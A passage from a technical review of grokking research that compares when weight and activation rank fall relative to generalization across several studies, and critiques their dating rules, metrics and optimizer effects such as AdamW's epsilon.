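Weight decay probably explains that gap, since the network can stop using a direction well before decay removes it. In the made-up matrix, effective rank fell fastest about 2,400 steps after the unused directions began to fade, a delay of the same order as the gap. If this explanation is right, weaker weight decay should lengthen the gap. Mehendale and Chopra's runs can't test this, because none of their transformers with weaker decay grokked.

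The network already answers nearly every test pair correctly by the time effective rank falls fastest, so that part of the fall can't have caused the generalization. The earlier, smaller part overlaps with the rise in accuracy, so the timing doesn't rule out that it contributed.

### Networks that memorize without generalizing

Seven of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers memorized their training pairs but failed to reach 95% test accuracy within 25,000 steps. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, the effective rank of their MLP input matrices fell by 15–23%, compared with about 60% in the networks that grokked. Its fastest decline was 2 to 5 per 1,000 steps, compared with about 10 in the networks that grokked. Memorizing the data and then training for another 20,000 steps therefore isn't enough to produce the large drop.

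Six of the seven networks had a weaker weight decay, 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 1.0, which complicates the comparison in two ways. At 0.1, about two thirds of the size of the initial weights remains at step 4,000, so some of the later fall in those networks comes from random weights fading. But weaker decay also removes unused directions more slowly, which could keep the rank high for reasons unrelated to generalization. The seventh network had the same weight decay as those that grokked, and its effective rank fell by 15%. Its output counts shrank between step 5,000 and the end, from 33 to 26 for the MLP input matrix and from 70 to 55 for the unembedding, but the networks that grokked ended near 14 and 9.

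"Never grokked" also means only that these networks hadn't grokked by step 25,000. The three with a decay of 0.3 finished with test accuracies of 9–13%, about where the rise begins in the other runs. With that decay, the initial weights shrink as much in 25,000 steps as they do in 7,500 steps at the standard setting, and only the fastest of the standard runs had grokked by step 7,500. With longer training, these three might have grokked too. They are still useful as controls for memorization, since they had fitted their training data long before step 25,000 and had kept most of their rank.

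The controls for the one-hot MLP were five networks trained on random labels. Their effective rank fell by about 1%, compared with 10% in the MLPs that grokked. The comparison is loose because the random-label networks finished with only 84% of their training pairs correct.

### The one-hot MLP compresses much later

The order of events is clearer in the MLP without an embedding than in the transformer. Effective rank rose slightly, from 114.6 at the start of training to about 116 at the onset, while test accuracy climbed. Mehendale and Chopra found that effective rank took an average of 6,367 steps after the onset to fall 1% below its maximum, and that it fell fastest 9,667 steps after the onset. In all 15 runs, nearly all of the fall came after the network had generalized.

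They repeated the measurement with 15 runs each on multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113. In all 30 runs, rank started to fall after the onset, with an average delay of 6,300 steps for multiplication and 6,700 for addition. They also used Granger tests to check whether past values of one series help predict another. Changes in test accuracy helped predict changes in effective rank in all 15 of the original runs, while changes in effective rank helped predict changes in test accuracy in at most six. However, test accuracy is at 100% for most of training, so these tests provide little evidence beyond the order of the two changes.

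A network can grok before its rank falls at all, as the MLP does. But the MLP's later fall is small and the output count never drops, so this may not be the process that compresses the transformer. A later section traces this fall to the optimizer.

### How long the embedding takes to settle

Truong asks whether the rank of an embedding, measured at the moment of grokking, describes the finished network. The main experiments used a two-layer MLP on top of a learned embedding, trained on addition and multiplication modulo 59, with six seeds per setting and 200,000 steps per run. Truong held the total norm of the weights fixed at a multiple of the norm that an unconstrained run has when it groks, testing nine multiples for addition, from 1.00 to 1.40, and seven for multiplication.

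The effective rank at the onset was typically three to five times its final value. In the settings that grokked fastest, the embedding's effective rank was about 50 at the onset and about 7 at the end. In the slowest setting, it fell from about 10 to about 4.

An effective rank of 50 is almost no compression, since a random 59 × 128 matrix has an effective rank of about 47 by the squared variant. In the fast settings, the embedding was therefore still about as spread out as random weights when the network already answered 90% of the test pairs correctly. The fixed norm may have contributed, because rescaling the weights to a set total size partly undoes the uniform shrinking that removes initial weights in an ordinary run.

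Measuring the embedding's rank only at the onset can be misleading. At a multiple of 1.00, test accuracy levelled off near 99% and the embedding never compressed, ending at a rank of about 42. At 1.05, the network generalized fully and the embedding's rank fell to about 12. The two embeddings had similar ranks at the onset, 46 and 48, so a researcher who stopped there would have taken them for the same kind of solution.

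The effect also appeared under ordinary weight decay, without the fixed norm. After the onset, the median effective rank fell from 37 to 18 on addition, from 35 to 18 on multiplication, and from 23 to 3 on parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

### What the completion date measures

The long lag depends on how much of the fall in rank must happen before the fall counts as complete. Truong reports the median lag under several definitions of completion.

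| Rule | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the remaining fall | 11,500 | 10,500 |
| 90% (standard) | 18,000 | 17,000 |
| 95% | 24,750 | 25,500 |
| 90%, with the onset at 99% accuracy | 20,000 | 19,500 |

On addition, the first 80% of the fall in rank took 11,500 steps, the next 10% took 6,500, and the next 5% took 6,750. The fall therefore slows well before it is complete. An embedding whose rank falls from 50 to 7 meets the 80% rule at a rank of about 16 and the 90% rule at about 11. Truong defends a lag of more than 10,000 steps, which holds under every rule in the table.

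In the last row, a stricter accuracy threshold lengthens the lag, even though it moves the onset later, which by itself would shorten the lag. This happens because the rule measures the fall from the rank's value at the onset. A later onset leaves a smaller remaining fall, so the rank has to come closer to its final level before 90% of that fall is complete. On addition, Truong's medians imply that raising the threshold from 90% to 99% moves the onset about 4,000 steps later and the completion date about 6,000 steps later.

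The same feature means that the rule can never show that compression came first. Suppose an embedding's rank falls from 60 to 10 over a run and is 16.5 at the onset, when 87% of the fall is over. The rule does not record the drop until rank reaches 10.65, when nearly 99% of the fall is over, so it gives a positive lag. Truong's software includes a check that the reported lag is never negative. The result shows that embeddings continue to lose rank after the network generalizes, but it is not evidence about which change started first.

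A final level can also be misleading. With a weight decay of 0.5 and no fixed norm, the rank of the MLP's embedding was about 22 at the onset and plateaued for a long time. Then the total weight norm roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4. A completion date based on the end of that run would describe this second fall, long after grokking. Truong therefore requires the final level to be stable before using it.

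Completion dates are also only loosely tied to the onset. Larger norms delayed the onset fairly consistently, with a Spearman correlation (1 for identical orderings) of 0.85 on addition and 0.90 on multiplication, but the correlations with the completion date were only 0.29 and 0.18. Networks with larger norms grokked later but had less rank left to lose. An earlier analysis of four or five settings had given 0.95 on addition and 0.40 on multiplication, and Truong withdrew the conclusion drawn from it. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, by contrast, the steepest point of the fall moved almost exactly with the onset. The end of the fall may depend on things other than when the network generalizes.

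Truong also trained a single-layer transformer without normalization, similar in design to Mehendale and Chopra's. At the onset, the embedding's rank was typically 1.3 to 1.4 times its final value, and the unembedding's was 1.4 to 1.5 times. The median lag was about 27,000 steps. The runs were erratic. Only 30 of 39 reached 90% test accuracy, and with the same norm the onset could come at step 1,000 or after step 100,000. Still, the networks were similar, which suggests that much of the difference in timing comes from the event each study measured. Mehendale and Chopra measured when the rank fell most steeply, about 900 steps after the onset, while Truong measured when the drop was complete, tens of thousands of steps after it. Mehendale and Chopra stopped training at step 25,000, too early to see such a slow final decline.

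### The effect of LayerNorm

A better measure for finding a lead is the share of the whole fall that is over by the onset:

(initial rank − rank at onset) / (initial rank − final rank).

It is near 1 if the embedding compresses before the network generalizes and near 0 if it compresses afterwards. Truong used it to compare an MLP, a transformer without normalization, and the same transformer with LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales each internal vector to a standard mean and spread. All three were trained with ordinary weight decay.

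| Network | Share of the fall over by the onset | Rank at the onset relative to final rank |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 | about 1.5 |
| MLP | 0.66 | about 1.5 |
| Transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 | about 3.2 |

By this measure, most of the compression in two of the three networks had occurred by the time they reached 90% test accuracy. Compression could still end much later, because when it finishes depends on the last few percent of the compression.

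However, the share is measured from the initial rank, so it includes the decay of the random weights. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, excluding that decay reduced the share for the MLP input matrix from about two thirds to 37%. Such decay probably also accounts for much of the 0.87, which is close to the 78% they found for the embedding when they counted from step 0.

The decay could also affect the LayerNorm comparison. If the network with LayerNorm reached 90% accuracy sooner, its initial weights had less time to fade, which alone would lower its share. The comparison used few seeds and at most 60,000 steps, and Truong's larger transformer experiment had no version with LayerNorm, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

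Truong tested one explanation for it. LayerNorm makes the following layer insensitive to the length of its input vectors, so perhaps the network can give correct answers while its embedding is still high-rank, and compression happens only in a later phase that depends on the weight norm. Before the test, Truong set two conditions for accepting this explanation. A transformer whose only normalization rescales each embedding vector to a standard size had to have a share below 0.40, and its rank had to fall as the weight norm rose after the onset, with a correlation below −0.30.

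The correlation was −0.56, which met the second condition, but the share was 0.90. The network compressed as early as the one without any normalization. Insensitivity to the length of the embedding vectors therefore doesn't explain the delay. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, applies learned scaling factors and acts at several points in the network. Truong hasn't yet tested these parts separately.

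### Tasks that a network learns before its initial weights fade

Rank may be unusually likely to fall early in modular arithmetic, because grokking takes so long there. Xu's early-warning study includes six runs on tasks where grokking takes less time, three on nested brackets and three on the SCAN commands, and defines the onset of grokking as 95% test accuracy. Xu tracked the gap between the two largest singular values of an attention query matrix. This gap is small in a random matrix and large when one direction dominates.

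In all six runs, the gap was still small at the onset and grew for thousands of steps afterwards. In one of the bracket runs, the largest singular value at step 20,000 was 1.24 and the second was below 0.001. Xu concludes that one direction comes to dominate because weight decay acts on a network that already generalizes. Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic had placed this change before grokking.

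The time available for decay may explain the difference. The bracket networks reached the onset between steps 600 and 1,400 at a learning rate of 0.001. The SCAN networks took 2,500 to 4,000 steps, but at a tenth of that rate. If weight decay acts as it does in the standard runs, the initial weights still had 25–55% of their size at the onset in the bracket networks, and 67–78% in the SCAN networks. That much random weight would by itself keep the leading singular values close together. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, less than 1% was left at the earliest onset.

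Xu's controls, which were trained without weight decay, never generalized, and their gaps stayed small throughout. This confirms that weight decay opens the gap but doesn't separate the effect of weight decay from that of generalization. On modular addition, a gap in the query matrix is also weak evidence of generalization, because the query matrices in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers ended with one direction per head whether or not the network grokked.

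### Whether the two changes coincide

Truong presents the long lag as a correction to Yunis and colleagues, who wrote that the drop in validation loss coincides with low-rank behaviour. In discussing their plots, however, Yunis and colleagues tie the drop in loss to the onset of low-rank behaviour, while Truong measures when that behaviour is complete. Both descriptions would fit a rank that starts falling as the network generalizes and takes another 18,000 steps to settle.

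Mehendale and Chopra's results are a better test because they show when the drop starts and when it is steepest, in a similar transformer with the same weight decay. The drop overlaps with the rise in accuracy and moves with it from run to run, which supports a loose version of the claim. But it starts about 1,900 steps before the onset and is fastest 900 steps after it, so the results don't support "precisely". Yunis and colleagues worked from plots and gave no step counts, and a gap of 900 steps takes up less than 4% of the width of a plot that covers 25,000 steps. Yunis's thesis uses the same wording.

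Their introduction makes a stronger claim, describing a "simultaneous discovery of low-rank solutions across all weight matrices". This is harder to defend because the embedding's output count gets halfway through its fall 800 to 1,000 steps after those of the other three matrices. In the one-hot MLP, even the looser claim fails, because effective rank doesn't start to fall until thousands of steps after the network has generalized.

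## Timing of the rank drop in activations

In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the rank of the weights fell fastest after the network had generalized. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong et al.) reports the opposite order for activations in a similar transformer, which concentrated into fewer directions about 1,000 steps before test accuracy reached 99%. Activations and weights can change separately, so part of the difference could be real, but much of it comes from the accuracy threshold and from the point in the fall that each study uses to date it.

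### Why activations can change without the weights

If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the covariance of its outputs is

Σ_out = W Σ_in Wᵀ,

where Σ_in is the covariance of the inputs. The spectrum of the activations therefore depends on the inputs as well as on W. The rank of the activations can fall while W stays the same, because an earlier layer has started to send fewer directions.

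Weight decay can also lower the rank of W without changing the activations, by removing directions that no input reaches and that therefore add nothing to the output. Because decay removes these unused directions gradually, there is reason to expect the activations to lose rank before the weights do.

Nonlinear functions further weaken the link between the rank of the weights and the rank of the activations, because they can raise the rank of the activations. When points on a circle pass through hidden units that each set a different part of the circle to zero, the outputs contain higher frequencies, which need extra directions. In the transformers that grokked, Mehendale and Chopra found that the MLP's hidden activations needed 17 of their 512 directions, while the weight matrix before them needed 13 and the one after them about 9.

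The rank of the activations and the rank of the embedding can also respond differently to the same setting. Truong trained transformers at several fixed weight norms. Models with larger norms ended with higher-rank activations (Spearman correlation 0.82), but the embedding's final rank was not clearly related to the norm (0.14).

### A fall in entropy before 99% accuracy

Truong's group trained a single-layer transformer on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, with the standard learning rate and weight decay and ten random seeds. At regular intervals they passed 512 training examples through the network and recorded the 128-number vector that enters the unembedding. From the eigenvalues of its covariance they computed each direction's share pₖ of the variance, and then the normalized spectral entropy

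H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln 128.

H is 1 when all directions have equal variance and 0 when one direction has all of it. The published values are easier to read when converted to 128^H, which is the squared variant of effective rank because covariance eigenvalues correspond to squared singular values.

| Point in training | H | Equivalent number of equal directions |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after memorization | 0.79 | 46 |
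| Onset (99%), highest of ten runs | 0.654 | 24 |
| Onset, average | 0.609 | 19 |
| Onset, lowest of ten runs | 0.584 | 17 |
| End of training, average | 0.570 | 16 |

The group dated the collapse to the first measurement at which H had dropped by more than 0.05 over five measurements. Such a drop removes about a fifth of the equivalent directions. The collapse came before the onset in all ten runs, by an average of 1,020 steps. The average onset was at step 14,360.

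H dropped by another 0.039 after the onset, at nearly three times its average rate between memorization and the onset. The size and rate of this drop imply that the runs stopped only about 1,100 steps after the onset. The drop looks more like the second half of one fall that spans the onset than the slow refinement the group describes. The fall in weight rank also spans the onset in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers.

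### Whether every run crosses 0.609 first

The paper also makes the stronger claim that H crossed a critical value of 0.609 before the onset in every run. This can't be right, because 0.609 is the average of the ten values at the onset. Some runs must have been above 0.609 at that moment, and the highest was at 0.654. Since the paper describes H as falling steadily, those runs can't have dipped below 0.609 earlier and risen again.

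The paper reports five more runs with the same settings, whose values at the onset were 0.555, 0.607, 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654. Three of the five networks had therefore generalized without crossing the threshold. At the average rate of decline after the onset, the network at 0.654 would have needed about 1,250 more steps to cross it.

The paper reports a lead of 1,020 steps for both the drop of 0.05 and the crossing, but only the lead for the drop is compatible with the individual values. The paper also suggests stopping training at the crossing to save about 7% of the steps without losing accuracy. By its own timing, however, a network stopped there would not yet have reached 99% accuracy.

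### The forecast

Truong's group fitted a formula for the number of steps left before the onset:

ΔT = C₁ (H − 0.609)^γ + C₂, with C₁ = 245,000, γ = 1.65 and C₂ close to 0.

The fit predicts about 5,500 more steps before onset at H = 0.709 and about 1,750 at H = 0.659. Its R² is 0.543, so it accounts for roughly half the variation in the remaining time. A single forecast has a 95% range of about ±6,000 steps, which is wide when the average onset is at step 14,360. The roughly 1,400 measurements behind the fit come from only ten runs.

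Of the seven predictors compared, entropy's distance from 0.609 predicted the remaining time best, with an R² of 0.51. The total weight norm had an R² of 0.07. The comparison left out the simplest predictor, the number of steps already taken.

Two of the published accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. The average error of 4.1% is a percentage of the onset step and applies one step before the onset. Guessing at that point that grokking was about to happen would have given a smaller error. The other figure, an average warning of 12,370 steps, is counted from the first time the forecast came within 20% of the true onset. But at H = 0.79, soon after memorization, the formula gives about 14,600 steps for any run, which is close to the average onset. A typical run therefore meets the 20% condition almost at once, before its entropy provides any information specific to that run.

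### Mixing activations during training

To test whether the fall in entropy causes generalization, Truong's group tried to prevent it. At each step they blended every example's activation vector with that of the next example in the batch,

zᵢ′ = 0.9 zᵢ + 0.1 zᵢ₊₁,

and trained on the average of the losses from the original and the blended vectors. All ten runs still grokked, about 5,000 steps later than the baseline (p = 0.044). In a further 30 runs the group also rescaled the weights so that their norm followed the baseline's. Of these, 28 grokked, with an average delay of 8,304 steps.

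The blending doesn't act on the entropy directly, however. If the examples in a batch are in random order, the blended vectors have covariance

0.9² Σ + 0.1² Σ = 0.82 Σ.

Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so the shares pₖ and the entropy stay the same. Any effect on entropy must come from a change in what the network learns. Blending makes the task harder, since the network must give the answer for one pair from a vector that contains a tenth of another pair's vector. That could slow learning for reasons unrelated to the spectrum. The group acknowledges possible side effects on the gradients, AdamW's running averages and attention, and therefore calls the evidence interventional rather than causal. A useful control would be a disturbance that makes the task equally hard but lets the entropy fall normally.

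The paper also reports that mixing kept H from falling below 0.609, yet all ten networks generalized. If H stayed that high in every run, crossing the threshold isn't necessary for generalization, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the collapse is "necessary but not sufficient".

The control for weight norm also leaves open whether the norm affects the timing. Fixing the norm lengthened the delay by more than 3,000 steps compared with mixing alone, but the two averages come from different numbers of runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

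### Permutations, and an MLP that never generalized

The group repeated the measurement on S₅, the table for composing permutations of five objects, which has 120 possible answers. All ten networks grokked, after 4,380 steps on average, with H at 0.655. The rule for dating the collapse detected it before the onset in only five of them. The group attributes this to the detection window, which at about 1,000 steps is long for such short runs. That may be the reason, but the other five runs still don't show that the collapse came first. Multiplication and subtraction modulo 97 had the same average entropy at the onset, 0.589. The paper also gives the same average onset for both, step 21,560, which is an odd coincidence for separate sets of runs.

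An MLP trained on addition modulo 41 is the clearest evidence against treating low entropy as a sign of generalization. It memorized its training data within 500 steps, and its entropy H then fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far lower than in any of the transformers, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. A transformer on the same task grokked at step 1,600.

Entropy measures how concentrated the activations are, but not which directions they concentrate in. To identify these, the group correlated the main directions of the activations with the cosines and sines of the correct sum. In the transformers on addition modulo 97, the average of the best correlations rose from about 0.25 after memorization to 0.62 at the onset. In the MLP, the highest correlation was 0.05, because the activations had collapsed onto directions unrelated to the circles.

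The group suggests that attention helps a network find the circles and that MLPs lack this advantage, citing earlier work in which MLPs failed to grok modular arithmetic. But Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs did grok it, so something in this set-up probably prevented grokking. The small table (1,681 pairs) may have contributed.

### Feature rank in deep MLPs

Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, measured the rank of activations, or feature rank, in MLPs that learned to recognize handwritten digits. The MLPs had 4, 8 or 12 layers of 400 units each. To produce grokking, they made the initial weights eight times the usual size and used weak weight decay. Their measure counts the singular values of a layer's activation covariance that exceed a tiny fraction of the largest, so the count can fall just because the largest value grows.

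When the 12-layer network was trained on few images, feature rank began to fall at about the time test accuracy began to rise. With 7,000 images the pattern was more complicated, and test accuracy improved in two separate surges.

| Stage of training (12 layers, 7,000 images) | Test accuracy | Feature rank |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Low | Falls |
| While the network fits its training data | First surge | Rises |
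| After it has fitted them | Second surge | Falls again |

Fan and colleagues call this a double descent of feature rank. During the first surge, rank and accuracy rose together, so a network can improve on unseen images while its activations spread into more directions, perhaps because it is still acquiring features it needs. Only the second surge came with a falling rank. This surge resembles grokking because it comes after the network has fitted the training data.

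The fall was strongest in the later layers. With 5,000 training images, feature rank was below 300 in one layer of the 4-layer network, three layers of the 8-layer network and six layers of the 12-layer network. The deeper networks also generalized later. Total weight norm was much less informative, because networks trained on different numbers of images had almost the same norm throughout, although their accuracy and feature rank changed differently.

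Yunis notes that the fall in feature rank agrees with the fall in weight rank in the same kind of 12-layer MLP. Since the two results come from separate experiments and from plots, they don't establish which rank fell first.

### A temporary rise in intrinsic dimension

Three other groups measured intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set. It can be much lower than rank. A circle spans two directions but has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single angle locates any point on it. The usual estimator, TwoNN, compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points on a line, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions.

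In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) trained 16 two-layer transformers on modular division, varying the amount of data and weight decay. The intrinsic dimension of the last layer's activations dropped suddenly when a network grokked. Its lowest value averaged 8.5 in the networks that grokked and 16.2 in those that didn't. Some of this gap may come from the training settings rather than from grokking, since Brown and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay lowers the dimension in image classifiers that all fit their training data perfectly.

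In the runs that grokked late, the dimension jumped as accuracy began to rise, then fell below its earlier plateau. Brown and colleagues suggest that the network was escaping from a local minimum of the loss. A single measurement at the first sign of generalization would have shown the activations becoming more complex. Truong cites this spike as independent evidence that measuring at that point can misrepresent the finished network.

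In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) trained networks on addition modulo 197. The dimension rose during the first few thousand steps, while the network memorized, and then dropped in the runs that grokked. In runs trained on only 10% or 15% of the addition table, which never grokked, it rose and then stayed mostly flat. *Less is More* says that the drop predicts grokking, and measuring it is practical because it needs only training examples. But in the paper's plots, the drop coincides with the start of the rise in validation accuracy, so it gives little advance warning of that rise.

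In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern on the same task. The dimension was 20–25 during memorization and about 5 after grokking. They also timed a related change, in how closely the network's learned vectors cluster, by shifting the curves for clustering and test accuracy against each other until their changes lined up best. This method needs no accuracy threshold. In the transformer, changes in accuracy came about 1,000 steps before the matching changes in clustering. In an MLP that also grokked, the two were simultaneous. They saved the networks every 500 steps, so the lag in the transformer is only two measurements long.

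### How the accuracy threshold creates a lead

Test accuracy takes thousands of steps to rise and reaches 99% only near the end of that rise. Whether an event in the middle comes before or after the onset of grokking therefore depends on the accuracy threshold used to define onset. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, for example, weight rank typically started to fall after accuracy had first reached 10% but about 830 steps before it reached 50%.

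The same networks give a rough idea of how accurate a network is 1,020 steps before it reaches 99% test accuracy. They already answered about 60% of the test pairs correctly roughly 740–960 steps before reaching 95%, and they reached 99% later still. If accuracy rose at a similar pace in the networks of Truong's group, those networks already answered most test pairs correctly when the entropy collapse registered. Truong's networks had less training data, however, so the pace may have differed, and the group reports the lead only for the 99% threshold. Measuring test accuracy at each collapse would show how many pairs the networks answered correctly at that point.

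| Quantity | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Activation entropy (Truong's group) | Drop of more than 0.05 within the window | 1,020 steps before 99% accuracy |
| Intrinsic dimension of activations (Ruppik and colleagues) | Start of the fall | As accuracy starts to rise |
| Rank of the MLP input matrix (Mehendale and Chopra) | Start of the fall | 1,888 steps before 95% accuracy |
| Rank of the MLP input matrix (Mehendale and Chopra) | Steepest point | 905 steps after 95% accuracy |
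| Rank of the embedding in an MLP (Truong) | 90% of the remaining fall | 17,000–18,000 steps after 90% accuracy |

When both falls are dated near their start, the weights change no later than the activations, and may change earlier. Activations appear to change before generalization and weights after it because an early point in one fall is being compared with a late point in the other. The two dating rules differ in sensitivity, though, since Mehendale and Chopra's is met once the fall reaches a fifth of its top speed, while the entropy rule is met only after about a fifth of the equivalent directions have been lost.

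A fair comparison requires measuring the ranks of the activations and weights in the same run. Truong did this in the larger transformer experiment and found that both ranks were typically still above their final values at the 90% onset.

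## Experiments that vary weight decay and the optimizer

Effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values, so it can fall when only the small ones shrink or when only the large ones grow. The norm of the matrix distinguishes the two cases, because it falls in the first and rises in the second.

Weight decay has two opposing effects on effective rank. It lowers effective rank by removing directions that the gradient doesn't sustain. It also keeps effective rank high by limiting the growth of the largest singular values. Decay shrinks every singular value by the same fraction, so larger values lose more per step and need stronger gradients to keep growing. At 0.1% per step, a value of 200 loses 0.2 and a value of 10 loses 0.01. More decay can therefore lower or raise the final rank, depending on which effect is stronger in a given network.

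### Unused directions that fade

Yunis and colleagues retrained their image, speech and language networks with weight decay coefficients from 0 to 10, using three random starting points for each. They plotted results for four coefficients per network. The last column below is calculated from each network's peak learning rate.

| Network | Optimizer | Coefficients plotted | Shrinkage per step at the highest |
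|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (image classification) | SGD with momentum | 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 10% |
| UNet (image generation) | AdamW | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 | 0.3% |
| LSTM (speech recognition) | AdamW | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 | 0.3% |
| Transformer (language) | AdamW | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 | 0.6% |

In all four networks, increasing weight decay lowered the effective rank, until too much decay made the weights collapse toward zero. Yunis and colleagues suggest that training preserves the large singular values because they matter most for the error, while decay shrinks the rest.

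VGG-16 collapsed at a smaller weight decay coefficient than the other models, and the researchers think its optimizer may be the reason. The shrinkage rates support this. VGG-16 was trained with SGD (plain gradient descent on small batches), which adds the decay term to the gradient, and a momentum of 0.9 then multiplies the term's effect by ten. A coefficient of 0.1 therefore shrinks VGG-16's weights far faster than a coefficient of 10 shrinks the transformer's.

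The networks could still reach a low training loss under strong weight decay. Deleting the smaller half of their singular values also did less damage than at weaker decay, so the networks relied more on the larger half. Yunis and colleagues take this as a sign that decay helps generalization partly by lowering rank. But their plots for this experiment show training loss, so they establish only that a lower-rank network can still fit its training data.

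The mechanism may also be less direct in VGG-16 than in the other networks. Its batch normalization makes most layers insensitive to the size of their weights, so weight decay in those layers acts largely by speeding up learning.

In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, unused directions faded before any generalization. None of the models had grokked by step 5,000, but the number of directions holding 99% of the MLP input matrix's squared norm already depended on weight decay.

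| Weight decay | Initial weights remaining at step 5,000 | Directions holding 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 113 |
| 0.3 | 22% | 92 |
| 1.0 | 0.7% | about 74 |

The difference in rank at this step comes mostly from leftover random weights, but a researcher who compared ranks here would mistake it for evidence that stronger decay produces simpler solutions.

Li reports a case in which ordinary decay hardly lowered rank. In a two-layer transformer with normalized queries and keys, the stable rank of the query and key matrices stayed near 25 for 3,000 steps, and test accuracy stayed below 50%. Li attributes this to the normalization, since decay can't change what such a layer computes once the gradients vanish. Another possible reason is that the decay was too weak, because Li's sweep stopped at a coefficient of 0.05, a twentieth of the standard value. At the usual learning rate of 0.001,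 that coefficient would shrink an unsupported direction by only 14% in 3,000 steps.

### Leading directions that grow

Weight decay has the opposite effect in Mehendale and Chopra's one-hot MLP, trained with squared error. They trained it with five weight decay coefficients, using five seeds for each, and every run grokked. The last two columns give values at steps 20,000 and 100,000, and "size" is the square root of the sum of squared singular values.

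| Weight decay | Onset (95%) | Late fall in effective rank | Final effective rank | Largest singular value | Size of the 63 weakest directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,700 | 14.9% | 98.7 | 114 to 251 | 320 to 358 |
| 0.001 | 12,700 | 14.4% | 99.3 | 113 to 249 | 320 to 354 |
| 0.01 (default) | 12,700 | 9.7% | 104.9 | 111 to 205 | 320 to 347 |
| 0.05 | 12,800 | 2.2% | 113.7 | 101 to 151 | 321 to 342 |
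| 0.1 | 13,400 | 0.5% | 116.7 | 92 to 108 | 311 to 346 |

Weight decay barely changed when the network grokked, but it nearly eliminated the later fall in rank. The weakest directions ended at about the same size in every run, but the largest singular value more than doubled without decay and grew by only a sixth with the strongest decay. In this network, rank falls because the leading directions grow, and decay limits that growth.

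With a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, a direction that received no gradient would shrink to 0.03% of its size between steps 20,000 and 100,000. The weak directions instead grew by 11%, so the gradient must sustain them, as we would expect of a network whose training target contains every frequency.

The leading directions keep growing after accuracy reaches 100% because the outputs are still too small. The target for the right answer is 1, but with the default decay the median output for that answer was 0.60 at step 20,000 and 0.73 at the end. The hidden units square their input, so multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by c³. Slightly larger weights therefore bring the right output closer to its target. Mehendale and Chopra confirmed that reducing the error pushes the weights to grow. The cosine between the weights and the direction that most reduces the error rose from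 0.19 at step 20,000 to 0.89 at the end. Over the same period, the share of the first layer's squared gradient in its 65 leading directions rose from 43% to 87%.

This late fall also occurred in MLPs that used ReLU or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, instead of squared hidden units. Their effective rank fell by 14–17% after they grokked.

### How AdamW's epsilon sets the late fall

The gradients behind this growth are tiny, with the norm of the full gradient at about 0.0000034 at step 20,000. A constant in AdamW that most experimenters leave at its default affects how far such small gradients move the weights.

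AdamW's update direction is

D = m / (√v + ε),

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. When √v is much larger than ε, the division cancels the gradient's scale, so small gradients can produce updates as large as big ones do. Late in the MLP's training, this cancellation stopped. At step 20,000, √v was already below ε for 87% of the weights, and by the end it was below ε for nearly all of them. The denominator is then close to ε, and a full step becomes approximately

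W(new) = (1 − ηλ) W − (η/ε) m.

This is gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of η/ε. With η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the effective learning rate is 100,000.

To test this explanation, Mehendale and Chopra took three networks at step 20,000 and trained them to step 100,000 with different optimizers. They adjusted the decay coefficient so that the weights shrank by the same fraction per step in every run except one, which had no decay.

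| Optimizer after step 20,000 | Effective learning rate | Largest singular value | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 111 | 115.1 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 85 | 117.8 |
| Gradient descent | 1,000 | 85 | 117.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 120 | 114.8 |
| Gradient descent | 10,000 | 126 | 114.6 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸ (default) | 100,000 | 203 | 104.8 |
| Gradient descent | 100,000 | 148 | 108.3 |
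| SGD with momentum | 100,000 | 216 | 103.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸, no decay | 100,000 | 261 | 97.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁹ | up to 1,000,000 | 318 | 94.7 |

Optimizers with the same effective learning rate gave similar results. At 1,000, AdamW and gradient descent both shrank the largest singular value, and effective rank rose. At 100,000, gradient descent reproduced most of the default run's late fall in effective rank, and SGD with momentum reproduced all of it. The fall therefore doesn't depend on Adam's rescaling of individual weights. All these networks kept 100% test accuracy with effective ranks from 95 to 118, so this part of the fall has no visible connection to generalization.

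The swaps also change the relative strength of weight decay, however. The approximate step above is the one gradient descent would take on the original error plus a penalty of ½λε‖W‖², so raising ε tenfold slows learning and makes decay ten times as strong relative to the gradient. The results fit this reading, since two setups with the same λε ended at similar effective ranks. The run with ε = 10⁻⁷ and a decay of 0.01 ended at 114.8, and the networks trained from the start with ε = 10⁻⁸ and a decay of 0.1 ended at 116.7. Repeating the swaps without decay would show how much of the effect comes from speed alone.

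The learning rate and decay coefficient therefore aren't enough to reproduce a late fall in rank, because two studies that match on both could still get different final ranks if their software sets ε differently.

### Faster grokking and higher final rank

In the cross-entropy version of Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, trained at a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay strongly affected both the onset and the final rank.

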